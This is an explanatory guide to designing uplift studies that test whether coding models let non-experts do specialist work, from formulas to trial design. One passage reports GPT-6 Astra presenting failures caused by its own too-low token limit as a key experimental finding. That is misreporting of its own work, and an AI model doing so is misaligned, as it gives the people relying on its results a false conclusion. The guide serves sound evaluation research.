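# How to measure whether coding models have made a specialist task accessible to non-experts

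## What it means for a specialist task to become accessible

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to written instructions. A coding agent is a language model that also runs the code it writes, reads the results and continues working with little human input. People who never learned to program now use coding agents for jobs that used to need a programmer. Researchers measure how much difference a model makes by running uplift studies. In the simplest version, they randomly split volunteers into a group with a model and a group without one, give both groups the same task and compare the results. The difference in performance is the uplift. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) used this method to study programming a robot. Researchers are usually interested in the uplift for novices, who lack the specialist skill the task has required but may have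 other skills. Experts are trained and practised in that specialism.

The question often arises from an anecdote. In September 2026, the tech journalist Arjun Krishna Lal, who can't code, described in TechSpot's *I Vibecoded Morrowind, Duke Nukem, and Serious Sam Onto an iPhone* how he used AI agents to get three old PC games running on a phone. Duke Nukem 3D and Serious Sam took a little under a week and most of the weekly usage on a $100 ChatGPT account. Morrowind took several weeks, during which he hit dead ends and rethought how to work with the AI.

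Lal's success may mean that porting games to phones has become accessible to people who can't program, but Lal may also have been lucky or had a lot of help. The work built on existing open-source projects, so other programmers had already done part of the job, and Lal had been getting games to run on unsupported devices since childhood. We can't tell these explanations apart from one success. We would also need to know how other non-programmers do with and without the same agents, how a professional does, and whether the agent needed Lal at all.

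Benchmarks also don't settle whether a task has become accessible to non-experts. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to score a model's answers, and a high score is easily mistaken for evidence of what people can now do. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 16 people who run uplift studies, points out that the usual evaluation methods mostly compare AI systems with each other and often miss the effect on users.

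### Five quantities and three formulas

Five success rates describe the situation. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Who attempts the task | Share who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| N₀ | Novices alone | 10% |
| N₁ | Novices with a model | 55% |
| E₀ | Experts alone | 70% |
| E₁ | Experts with a model | 90% |
| M | The model alone | 40% |

For people, "alone" means without a model but with the ordinary internet and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety tests in chemistry and biology, describes this unaided baseline as a common control group. For the model, "alone" means a solo run, in which a person only starts the agent and approves its steps. "Succeed" means meeting a pass standard: a result, time limit, cost limit and level of reliability, all fixed before testing.

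Three formulas follow.

- Uplift = success with a model − success alone. For novices this is N₁ − N₀, and for experts E₁ − E₀.
- Skill gap closed = (N₁ − N₀) ÷ (E₀ − N₀).
- Difference in uplift = (N₁ − N₀) − (E₁ − E₀).

With the invented numbers, novice uplift is 45 percentage points and expert uplift is 20. Unaided experts lead unaided novices by 60 points, so the model brings novices 45/60, or 75%, of the way to the unaided expert level. When both groups use the model, experts' lead shrinks from 60 points to 35, a drop of 25 points that equals the difference in uplift. Both results can matter, because novices with the model get most of the way to the unaided expert level but remain 35 points behind experts who also use it.

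Whether a specialist task has become accessible depends heavily on what counts as success. In spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their skill set. Half had GPT-4 and training in using it, and the other half had training in ordinary web resources. Both groups were compared with 44 of the firm's data scientists working without AI. On a 90-minute Python task, scored by the share of steps done correctly, consultants without GPT-4 scored 63 points below the data scientists, and those with it scored 14 points below. GPT-4 therefore closed about 78% of the gap (49 of 63 points). However, no one without GPT-4 got a perfect score, and only five of the 167 consultants who handed in work with it did, about 3%. If the task is to deliver a correct analysis unsupervised, GPT-4 made it accessible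 to very few of these consultants.

Skill gap closed can also pass 100% while most attempts fail. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured four of the five quantities, leaving out experts with a model. On a hard virology test, novices with only the internet scored 0.051, novices with leading models from 2025 scored 0.277, and experts without models scored 0.222, so skill gap closed was 132%. The assisted novices were still far from getting most questions right, and the figure is high partly because the experts also scored low. Some of the novices' lead may come from extra time, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and the study gave novices ample time. When unaided experts do barely better than unaided novices, small changes in either score can change the ratio greatly, and when they do no better, the ratio is meaningless.

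Uplift can also be negative. Paskov and colleagues call the term "human uplift study" a misnomer because some studies find that AI access doesn't improve performance.

People also define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares definitions. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors. OpenAI has used the word for changes in a model's own performance between versions, with no human involved. The paper proposes a template sentence with blanks for the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison, the period and the limits of the finding. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what its study showed. For the consultants,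 the completed template would read roughly as follows, leaving out the uncertainty: among consultants at one firm, access to GPT-4 and training in it raised the share of correct steps on a 90-minute Python task by 49 points, compared with training in web resources, in spring 2024; claims about other people, tasks or models need separate evidence.

### A large gain can leave a task out of reach

Suppose 1% of novices pass alone and 5% pass with a model. The pass rate is five times higher with the model, but 19 out of 20 novices who use it still fail, so the task is about as inaccessible as before to a novice who wants the job done.

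If 60% of novices pass alone and 90% pass with a model, the ratio is only 1.5. Most novices could already do the task, so the model hasn't really made it accessible to them. It has made them more reliable, which may be very valuable but is a different finding from making the task accessible.

| Case | Alone | With a model | Gain in points | Ratio of rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, rare success | 1% | 5% | 4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
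| Biology study, overall | about 5% | over 17% | about 12 | about 3.5 | 4.16 |
| Invented, task opens up | 10% | 55% | 45 | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| Invented, already common | 60% | 90% | 30 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The biology row comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, a figure that is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Odds ratios and plain ratios are close when success is rare but diverge as it becomes common. The odds ratio is larger for a rise from 60% to 90% than for a rise from 1% to 5%, while the plain ratio is much smaller. Neither ratio measures whether novices can now do these tasks, and by the adjusted average, more than four in five attempts by novices with models still failed.

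Judging access requires looking at the success rates themselves. A specialist task has become accessible when novices' success rate without the model (N₀) was low and their rate with it (N₁) reaches a threshold set in advance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) mentions volunteers who completed a protocol mostly successfully with no AI system, and in such cases a model can't add much access. The same paper states that uplift "is not well defined" and argues for several measures of success at key points along a task, which would at least show where novices get stuck.

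*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in a decision rule for weapons-related risks. Under this rule, an uplift is material only if it is both statistically significant and meaningfully large, and reliability across users is a separate criterion. Requiring both significance and size guards against the common mistake of treating a statistically significant rise as a large one. In a big enough trial, a rise from 1% to 5% can be statistically significant, but it is still only four percentage points.

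A low success rate still matters in two situations. The first is when people can try again. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success and the person can tell when it has worked, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If 5% instead means that one novice in twenty can do the task, retrying doesn't help the other nineteen. The second is when the concern is the total number of successes rather than any one person's chances. Out of a thousand attempts at something harmful, a rise from 1% to 5% turns 10 successes into 50. A security agency would be right to care about that increase, even though the task is still out of reach for nearly everyone who tries it.

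### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often confuse three claims: that the model can do the task, that a novice can do it using the model, and that many novices will do it.

A model's ability to do a task doesn't guarantee that a non-expert using the model can do it. On a set of molecular biology questions, Zhang and colleagues found that models alone scored 0.492, while novices with access to a range of models scored 0.253. Gupta and colleagues saw a related pattern. By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared in all four domains they studied, but only one domain showed material uplift.

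A novice with a model can also succeed where the model alone fails. The consultants' tasks were of this kind, because their makers wrote them so that ChatGPT's own answer would be wrong. Such a task may not stay out of a model's reach for long. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that Claude Opus 4.7 could do on its own most of a set of robot tasks that Opus 4.1 had failed the year before.

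Whether many novices will do a task depends on factors that a trial leaves out, such as cost, patience, interest and knowing that the task is possible. Game decompilation, which means rebuilding a game's source code from the finished program, seems to have changed a lot in a short time. Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI now easily does what used to be extremely difficult, and that a hobbyist community closed because of it. A few weeks later, McClure (2026) wrote in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some such communities had given up altogether. This is decent evidence that the work got easier, but weaker evidence that novices can now do it, because veterans using agents could produce the same surge in output as newcomers.

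The claim about many people also depends on when their skill is measured. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed distinguished how good people are at using AI for a task now from how good they would be after a few more years of practice. A trial measures current skill, but decisions about releasing a model often depend on how skilled people would become.

### Who needs the answer

Developers need evidence of whether models have made a task accessible to novices so they can decide on safeguards. Zhang and colleagues note that novice trials at the AI company Anthropic contributed to the stricter safety level it gave Claude Opus 4. These decisions depend most on how much models help novices with dangerous tasks, where even low success rates deserve attention. Governments have started to ask for evidence too. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and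 laws in California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations.

For employers, the question is whether someone from another department can now do a specialist's job. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested this at IG, a British financial technology company, examining whether outsiders with AI could match insiders' speed and quality, and whether it mattered how far from the field they started. Fortune (2026) describes the three groups: web analysts who regularly wrote for the company's site, marketing specialists who didn't usually write web articles, and data scientists and software developers whose work had no connection to writing. According to Business Report's *The ‘AI wall’ is real, and it’s limiting what workers can do*, the marketers with AI nearly matched the web analysts at developing article ideas. But expertise still mattered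 in the writing itself, and the data scientists and developers gained little. Testing only the marketers, and only on ideas, would have greatly overstated how accessible the job had become.

Teachers used to be able to judge skill fairly well from finished work, but coding agents can make that harder. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game, some with a coding agent and some with a chatbot that offered only short generic snippets. Among the chatbot users, those who scored higher on a background quiz tended to build better games. Quiz scores didn't predict game quality among the agent users, because nearly all their games were good, but they did predict how well those students understood their own code. The students had about five years of coding experience on average, so even the weaker ones weren't strictly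 novices, and both groups had some AI help. The result was starker for the consultants, who were further outside the field. When they answered technical questions without ChatGPT after the experiment, those who had used it earlier did no better than those who hadn't.

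## Choosing the task, the participants and the standard of success

The choices made before a trial largely determine what its results can show. Researchers have to choose the task before the participants, because whether someone is a novice depends on the skill the task needs. They set the pass standard last, because it should reflect what specialists in that field can deliver.

### Checking that the task needed a specialist

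A test of accessibility only makes sense for a task that unaided novices fail and unaided experts complete. The most direct way to check this is to run a pilot in which some people from both groups attempt the task unaided.

A handful of novices isn't enough to show that novices rarely pass a task. If all n of them fail, the true pass rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n for larger groups. This upper limit is 26% if ten out of ten fail and just under 10% if thirty out of thirty fail. In the Python task that Wiles and colleagues gave to consultants, none of the 133 who handed in work without GPT-4 got a perfect score, which puts the limit at about 2%.

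It's easier to forget to check how well experts do on the task. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, people with PhDs or similar professional experience scored 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. AISI made the questions hard on purpose, which helps it tell strong models apart. But if specialists score below 50%, a novice who matches them hasn't shown that they can do a specialist's job.

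Novices can also fail for reasons unrelated to the specialist skill, such as being unable to install software or misreading instructions. Wiles and colleagues tried to remove some of these obstacles by giving participants written and video instructions for setting up a tool that runs Python in a web browser, and by explaining how to treat missing, junk and duplicate data. The task was meant to test whether people could write working code, so the researchers didn't want anyone to fail for not knowing how to clean a dataset.

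The next job is to find the step that holds novices back. The Python task had ten steps, all necessary for the right answer, and the researchers scored each one. Suppose that in a similar task 36 of 40 unaided novices complete step 3, but only nine complete step 4 and seven finish. Step 4 is the obvious barrier, but there may be another at step 7 or 8 that is hard to detect because so few people get that far. Giving a new group of novices a working result for step 4 would show whether they can finish from there. AISI has similarly tested models separately on three stages of a simulated network attack.

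How to describe a gain depends on what was stopping novices before. If most of them got stuck installing the software, and a coding agent installs it for them, the agent has made the task accessible without supplying much specialist skill. That may be all an employer needs, but it's weaker evidence that the agent would help novices with other tasks in the same field, where installation may not be the problem.

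### The AI Security Institute's difficulty levels

Pilots are slow, so evaluators often ask specialists to judge how much skill a task needs. AISI does this for capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises where the player must find a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Its 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 model, written jointly with its American counterpart, US AISI, describes the scale, which runs from 0 (no security skill) to 6 (a well-resourced state), though the challenges only went up to 4.

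| Level | Person the level describes | What a solo pass by a coding agent shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical non-expert | Little or no security knowledge but some technical skill, such as a software engineer | It did something a technical newcomer could probably do |
| 2. Apprentice | One to three years of professional security work | It did something that probably needs some training |
| 3. Practitioner | Three to ten years | It solved a problem that normally needs solid experience |
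| 4. Expert | A veteran with deep knowledge of several areas | It solved a very hard problem, usually a self-contained one |

The people who wrote or adapted a challenge proposed its level, and an AISI security researcher then adjusted the ratings to make them consistent across the set. For 15 public challenges, the reviewers also had information on how competitors had done. Another 32 were private, so models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Private challenges also help in a trial with people, because unaided novices can't look up a published solution.

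Reviewers gave each challenge a separate level for each area it tested, up to nine in total, rather than one overall level. These areas included finding vulnerabilities and operating networks. The same challenge could be apprentice level in one area and technical non-expert level in another. A model may fail such a challenge because it lacks only one of the skills, which makes its score in the other area too low.

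The definitions of the labels have also changed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year's experience, while the 2024 report specified one to three years. Comparing results across AISI's publications therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

All of these ratings are judgements about what a person would need. UK AISI has since timed human experts on some tasks, which it considers a more objective measure of difficulty. However, other experts might be faster or slower, and UK AISI has few timings for the longest tasks. A task's difficulty for people may also differ from its difficulty for models. On a separate set of competition challenges, US AISI found that none of five models solved a challenge that took the fastest human team 29 minutes, while one model solved a 75-minute challenge on every attempt.

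In that 2024 test, o1 solved 79% of technical non-expert challenges at least once in ten attempts, and 36% of apprentice ones. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that by April 2026 this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. Even these challenges test particular skills in isolation. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

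The levels are most useful in designing a novice trial for ruling tasks out. A technical non-expert challenge is a bad choice for software engineers new to security, because by definition they should already be able to do it. A practitioner challenge is much better, if a pilot confirms the rating. If a model passed a practitioner challenge on its own, the trial would be more interesting, but the model's result wouldn't replace it.

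### Three kinds of non-expert

Non-experts may differ widely in at least three skills that matter for work with coding agents: knowledge of the field, programming, and practice with AI tools. A security novice may be an excellent programmer, and a biologist who can't program may know far more about a dataset than the engineer who could analyse it.

| Participants | Know the field? | Can program? | What success with an agent would show |
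|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers new to security | No | Yes | Programmers can do the task without security training |
| Biologists who don't program, analysing their own data | Yes | No | Field specialists can do the task without a programmer |
| Office workers with neither skill | No | No | People can do the task without either kind of training |

Each row splits again by how much practice participants have had with AI tools. Few research teams would have the resources to recruit all six groups, so they have to choose the people whose access matters for the decision at hand.

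The difference between the engineers and the office workers is especially easy to overlook because both groups are new to the field. Engineers can read an agent's code, notice when it has tested the wrong thing and understand error messages. They may succeed because the agent supplies the security knowledge and they supervise it. That result would be relevant to a company deciding whether its developers can take on security work. It wouldn't show that someone who has never programmed could do the same, and a failure by non-programmers wouldn't show that engineers would fail.

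Programming skill made a difference for the consultants, more than 60% of whom had never coded or knew only the basics. On the Python task, consultants with GPT-4 as a whole finished 14 points behind the data scientists, but those who described themselves as competent coders finished only 5 points behind. Competent coders still needed GPT-4, since those without it were 56 points behind. Coding skill helped less on a task that involved building a predictive model, where the difficulty lay in choosing and judging a method. Competent coders with GPT-4 were still 20 points behind on that task.

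Practice with AI tools is harder to measure. Hours of use are easy to count but may not teach people when to distrust an answer. Before the experiment, Wiles and colleagues asked participants how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems, and 80% thought it could solve at least three of five problems that it couldn't. Using GPT-4 increased this overconfidence, and after the tasks, those who had worked with it rated its chances on problems beyond its ability 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. A short test of whether people can spot a bad answer is probably a better measure of practice than asking how often they use a chatbot.

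The definition of a novice also differs between AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 described the actors by their resources (low to medium) rather than their training.

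A random sample of the public would fit none of these descriptions well. Many people have less scientific training than OpenAI and Anthropic had in mind, so a trial with them could understate the help that a science graduate would get. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify a skill level, so a group with a modest budget could include a specialist. The companies revise these documents often, so a trial meant to inform one of them should recruit participants who fit the wording in force at the time.

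### Choosing what to compare novices with

To measure uplift, researchers only need to compare novices with and without a model. To say how close the novices have come to specialists, researchers also need to compare them with unaided experts, experts with AI or a fixed reference solution.

Unaided experts are the natural comparison for accessibility because they perform at the level that used to require training. The consultants experiment is an early example, and its benchmark was the scores of volunteer data scientists from the same firm. Each consultant drew two tasks from a set of three, and the main analysis covers the 487 who completed both.

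| Task | Distance from benchmark without GPT-4 | Distance with GPT-4 | Skill gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and querying data in Python | 63 points | 14 points | 78% |
| Understanding statistics | 32 points | 12 points | 63% |
| Predicting football results | 0.43 | 0.26 | 40% |

The last column is derived from the paper's figures. The prediction task used a different scale because several models of the football data could be valid. The researchers measured how far each consultant's answer was from the nearest data scientist's answer, with zero meaning a match. This makes the data scientists right by definition, so a consultant who found a better method than any of theirs would have scored worse.

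GPT-4 helped the consultants on all three tasks, but it brought them much closer to the data scientists on Python than on prediction. The paper concludes that consultants using AI aren't interchangeable with data scientists. BCG, describing the same experiment for a business audience, asked whether generative AI could expand what workers can do and answered "an unequivocal yes". Both conclusions can be true, since a worker can do far more than before and still fall short of the specialist.

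The experiment had no data scientists using GPT-4, so it can't show how far behind the consultants would have been if the specialists had used the same tool, as most presumably would now. An employer deciding whether to keep hiring data scientists needs that comparison. A government that wants to know whether a dangerous skill has spread beyond specialists doesn't need it, because its concern is whether novices have reached a level that used to be rare.

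Later work has filled in some of what the experiment left out. The study at IG compared outsiders whose own work was closer to or further from the job, and showed that help with ideas didn't carry over equally to the writing. Other researchers have compared AI output with finished professional work instead of using a group of human experts. The Remote Labor Index, for example, covers freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

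A fixed reference is easy to reuse and stays the same as models change. But one professional's work doesn't show how often professionals reach that standard. If two equally good freelancers did every project and evaluators never called a tie, each would beat the other about half the time. A professional might therefore score closer to 50% than 100% on such an index. Having a second professional do a sample of the projects would show what the professional level is.

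The measured gap between novices and experts also depends on which experts are chosen. AISI's comparison group for biology and chemistry included people with PhDs and professionals with equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that policy experience may know a great deal about the field and still be slow at a laboratory calculation. If the experts rarely do the task being tested, the gap will be smaller, and a model that helps novices a little will appear to have closed most of it.

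### Setting the pass standard

Some tasks have an obvious standard of success. In a security challenge, for example, the player has to find a flag. The Python task also had one right answer, but so few consultants reached it that Wiles and colleagues made the share of correct steps their main measure. That was reasonable statistically, because a measure on which nearly everyone scores zero can't distinguish between people. But it changed the question from whether consultants could do the task to how much of it they could do. Evaluators can answer both questions by fixing the pass standard before testing and reporting partial credit separately.

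The time limit depends on how soon the result is needed. A hobbyist may be happy to spend three weeks on something that takes a professional a day, while a company under attack can't wait that long. Novices and experts need the same limit, or the comparison between them will partly reflect who had more time.

Cost matters more than it used to, because agents often do better with a larger budget. Developers measure this budget in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at the simulated company network, and its performance was still improving at that limit. AISI has also reported that raising the token limit changes which tasks agents can solve. The software around the model also affects cost. In one AISI test, an improved setup reached the same success rate with about 13% of the tokens. A model may complete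 a task with a $500 budget but fail with $5, so a pass standard should state a limit in money and name the setup.

How reliably a model must succeed can change a result just as much. On the competition challenges, o1 succeeded in 34.5% of its attempts on average but solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten tries. The higher figure is relevant if someone can retry freely and will recognise success. A stricter count makes more sense for work that has to be right every time. Mercor (2026), a company that tests agents on professional work, counts the tasks that a model solves in all four runs. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on this count, 56.3%, even though some comparable models solved more tasks at least once. A trial with people similarly needs to distinguish the share of novices who pass from how often a novice who passed could do so again.

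Quality is the hardest part to specify when a task has no single right answer. For laboratory protocols, AISI used a ten-point scale on which a score below five meant something essential was missing, and checked some scores by trying the protocols in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took tasks from its own staff and graded the results by hand. Its October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

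In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged the models' work by the standards they would apply to an employee, broken down into a list of requirements. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, but at 65% a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a low token limit that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, so its conclusion would have been wrong even if most of the experiment had been fine.

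In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November. The two in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. An index score ranks models against each other, so an evaluator with only the scores could have identified the two strongest models but would not have learned that their work fell short of that standard.

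That last result covers only the tasks left in the test, so it doesn't measure the share of Epoch's work that models can do. Before publishing the October scores, Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps a test difficult, but it also makes it more likely that no model passes any task.

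Hand grading is slow and its results depend on who does it, but models used as graders tend to favour their own output. Wiles and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 to grade open-ended answers and had a data scientist check the grading.

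## Running a controlled trial with novices

Randomly assigning enough novices to work with or without the model should make the two groups alike in everything else, so a difference in their results probably comes from the model. This design is standard in medicine, but trials of language models have problems that drug trials mostly don't. Control participants can open a chatbot in another tab, and a company can change the model halfway through the study.

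Paskov and colleagues interviewed their 16 practitioners about these problems in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, which ranged in size from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines, mostly adapted from fields with a longer history of trials. Many of the individual practices are well established in other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following the full set produces better AI studies.

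### Writing the plan and choosing the sample size

Before collecting any data, researchers should publish a dated plan, or preregistration, that names one main outcome, the pass standard, the rules for excluding people and the analysis. Naming one outcome matters because a team that tests 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level has a 46% chance of finding at least one apparent effect even if the model makes no difference. Readers can check whether the team switched outcomes by comparing the registered outcome with the one in the paper's summary.

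The plan also fixes the number of people. For a pass-or-fail outcome and two equal groups, a common formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [N₀(1 − N₀) + N₁(1 − N₁)] ÷ (N₁ − N₀)²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and N₀ and N₁ are the expected success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means the trial would detect a real rise from N₀ to N₁ four times out of five.

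Suppose a pilot suggests that 20% of unaided novices pass, and the team wants to detect a rise to 38%. The term in brackets is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.38 × 0.62 = 0.3956, and the squared difference is 0.18² = 0.0324, so n = 7.84 × 0.3956 ÷ 0.0324, or 96 people per group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 people per group, mainly because the formula divides by the square of a much smaller difference.

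| Rise to detect | People per group at the 5% level | People per group at the 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 55% | 14 | 23 |
| 20% to 38% | 96 | 163 |
| 5% to 17% | 103 | 175 |
| 60% to 65% | about 1,470 | about 2,490 |

The formula is rough for groups as small as those in the top row, so a careful team would recruit more people. The last column uses the stricter threshold that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI because early studies set precedents for a young field. The stricter threshold requires about 70% more people.

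The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. A two-group trial of that size could reliably detect a rise from 20% to about 44%. It would miss a rise from 20% to 38% more than four times in ten, and a careless reader might take the miss as evidence that the model doesn't help.

The sample size in the formula is the number of people, and repeated attempts by one person add less information than attempts by new people. If 12 people each attempt eight tasks, they make 96 attempts, but someone who does well on one task will probably do well on the next. The standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between attempts by the same person. With a correlation of 0.3, the 96 attempts carry about as much information as one attempt each from 31 people.

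### Recruiting and assigning participants

Researchers sometimes can't recruit or afford the people who matter most for a decision. Those who study misuse can't enrol real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose motives and constraints are different. One practitioner studied AI in legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

A short test of the specialist subject screens for novices better than questions about people's backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues relied on self-reports, and of their ten "non-STEM" participants, one had an associate's degree in computer science and another was taking a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. Both were probably still novices at virology, but a test would have shown how much biology they knew.

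Researchers should give this test, and ask about experience with AI tools, before anyone learns which group they are in. They can then sort recruits into bands and randomise within each one. If 40 recruits use chatbots every day and 60 hardly ever do, a random half of each band gets the model. The guidelines recommend this for trials with fewer than 500 participants, because chance can easily leave small groups unbalanced. A table of both groups' starting scores will show whether this has happened.

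Another option is to have each person do some tasks with the model and some without. Each person then serves as their own comparison, which makes a small trial much more sensitive. Zhang and colleagues did this with their non-STEM participants, who switched between conditions on successive tasks. But the order followed a fixed rule rather than chance, so participants could work out which condition came next and, in principle, save an awkward question for it. Participants may also learn a method from the model and use it in a later control task, which would make the measured uplift too small.

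### What the control group may use

The unaided baseline allows the ordinary internet and tools, but search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, had theirs add "-ai" to every Google search. They also explicitly allowed ordinary autocomplete in a code editor.

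One practitioner expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. In the trial with a true rise from 20% to 38%, if one in five control participants secretly used a model and benefited as much as the model group, the control group's pass rate would be 23.6%. The measured uplift would fall from 18 points to 14.4, and the trial would need 158 people per group instead of 96.

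Cheating can be hard to distinguish from skill in the final scores. Better signs are large blocks of code that appear all at once, sudden jumps in progress and control-group answers that closely resemble a model's. The practitioners suggested restricting laptops, blocking sites on the network and keeping the groups apart. After the study, some also let participants admit to using AI without penalty.

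Pay affects cheating too. A bonus for passing makes people try harder, as they would if the task mattered to them, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Most of the people who did Zhang and colleagues' written tasks were on-site staff paid by the hour, with no bonus, which probably reduced cheating but may also have reduced effort.

### Giving the other group the model

The model may change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. Paskov and colleagues judged this to be the only one of the nine challenges raised in the interviews that is specific to language models. One practitioner planned a security study around models that could run code and install tools, then began to see many more refusals from what was supposedly the same model.

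A change like this would typically appear as a step in the model group's results on a particular date, with no matching step in the control group. If it reaches the whole model group at once, the comparison with the control group still works, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If participants have different versions at the same time, it's much less clear what the trial is measuring. The best protection is for the provider to guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study. Failing that, researchers can record the version in every session and run the same few test prompts each day. Both groups should also take part throughout the study period, because if the control group goes first, a change in the model or the outside world will look like uplift.

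The software around the model also needs to stay the same throughout the trial. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, on a benchmark that involves reproducing scientific results. Accuracy was about 40% higher with the older version. A routine software update during a trial could therefore affect the results as much as a change of model.

Researchers sometimes change the models on purpose during a trial. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through, when Anthropic released it, because real users would have had it too. Only 11% of participants used it, and they found no significant effect on the results. Because of this change, the study estimates the effect of a changing selection of 2025 models and provides little evidence about any one of them.

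Researchers should decide before the trial how to score refusals. If the trial tests whether a public product helps novices, refusals are part of the product, and a participant who gives up because of one has failed. Refusals make it harder to measure what the underlying model could contribute, so a trial with that aim may need the developer to run it on a version that refuses less. In both cases, researchers should record the number of refusals, because a low pass rate caused by refusals means something different from one caused by bad advice.

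Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. This figure comes from an automated reading of what participants wrote, so it may miss people who had difficulty but didn't mention it. The same analysis labelled 25% of participants in the model condition as mentioning a model refusal, and 22% in the control condition, where nobody was supposed to use a model. Some control participants may have been recalling earlier tasks on which they did have models, or may have cheated. The labelling may also be unreliable.

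Participants with models also need to know how to use them. One practitioner expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices using them, so better use of the tools might have raised the novices' scores. Practitioners address this by screening for AI experience, balancing it between the groups or giving everyone an introduction. If only the model group receives training and it includes advice about the task, the result mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the training. In the consultants' experiment, both groups received training.

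### Time limits, logs and scoring

The time limit can decide the result. If most unaided novices are still making progress when time runs out, the trial measures how much faster people work with a model, and the novices might have passed without one given more time. Zhang and colleagues checked for this effectively by having participants submit their best guess and a confidence score from 1 to 100 every 30 minutes. On most of the task sets, scores rose over time for people with models and hardly moved for people without them, so more time would probably not have helped the control group much.

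Check-ins also show who gives up. Participants in that study could stop when they felt they had made no real progress since the last check-in. People who know they are in the control group may get discouraged and stop sooner, which inflates the measured uplift, or work harder to prove a point, which shrinks it. Researchers can't hide the assignment, because there's no convincing placebo for a chatbot, but they can compare session lengths and dropout rates between the groups and promise the control group access to the model afterwards. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group, so that a better layout doesn't count as help from the model.

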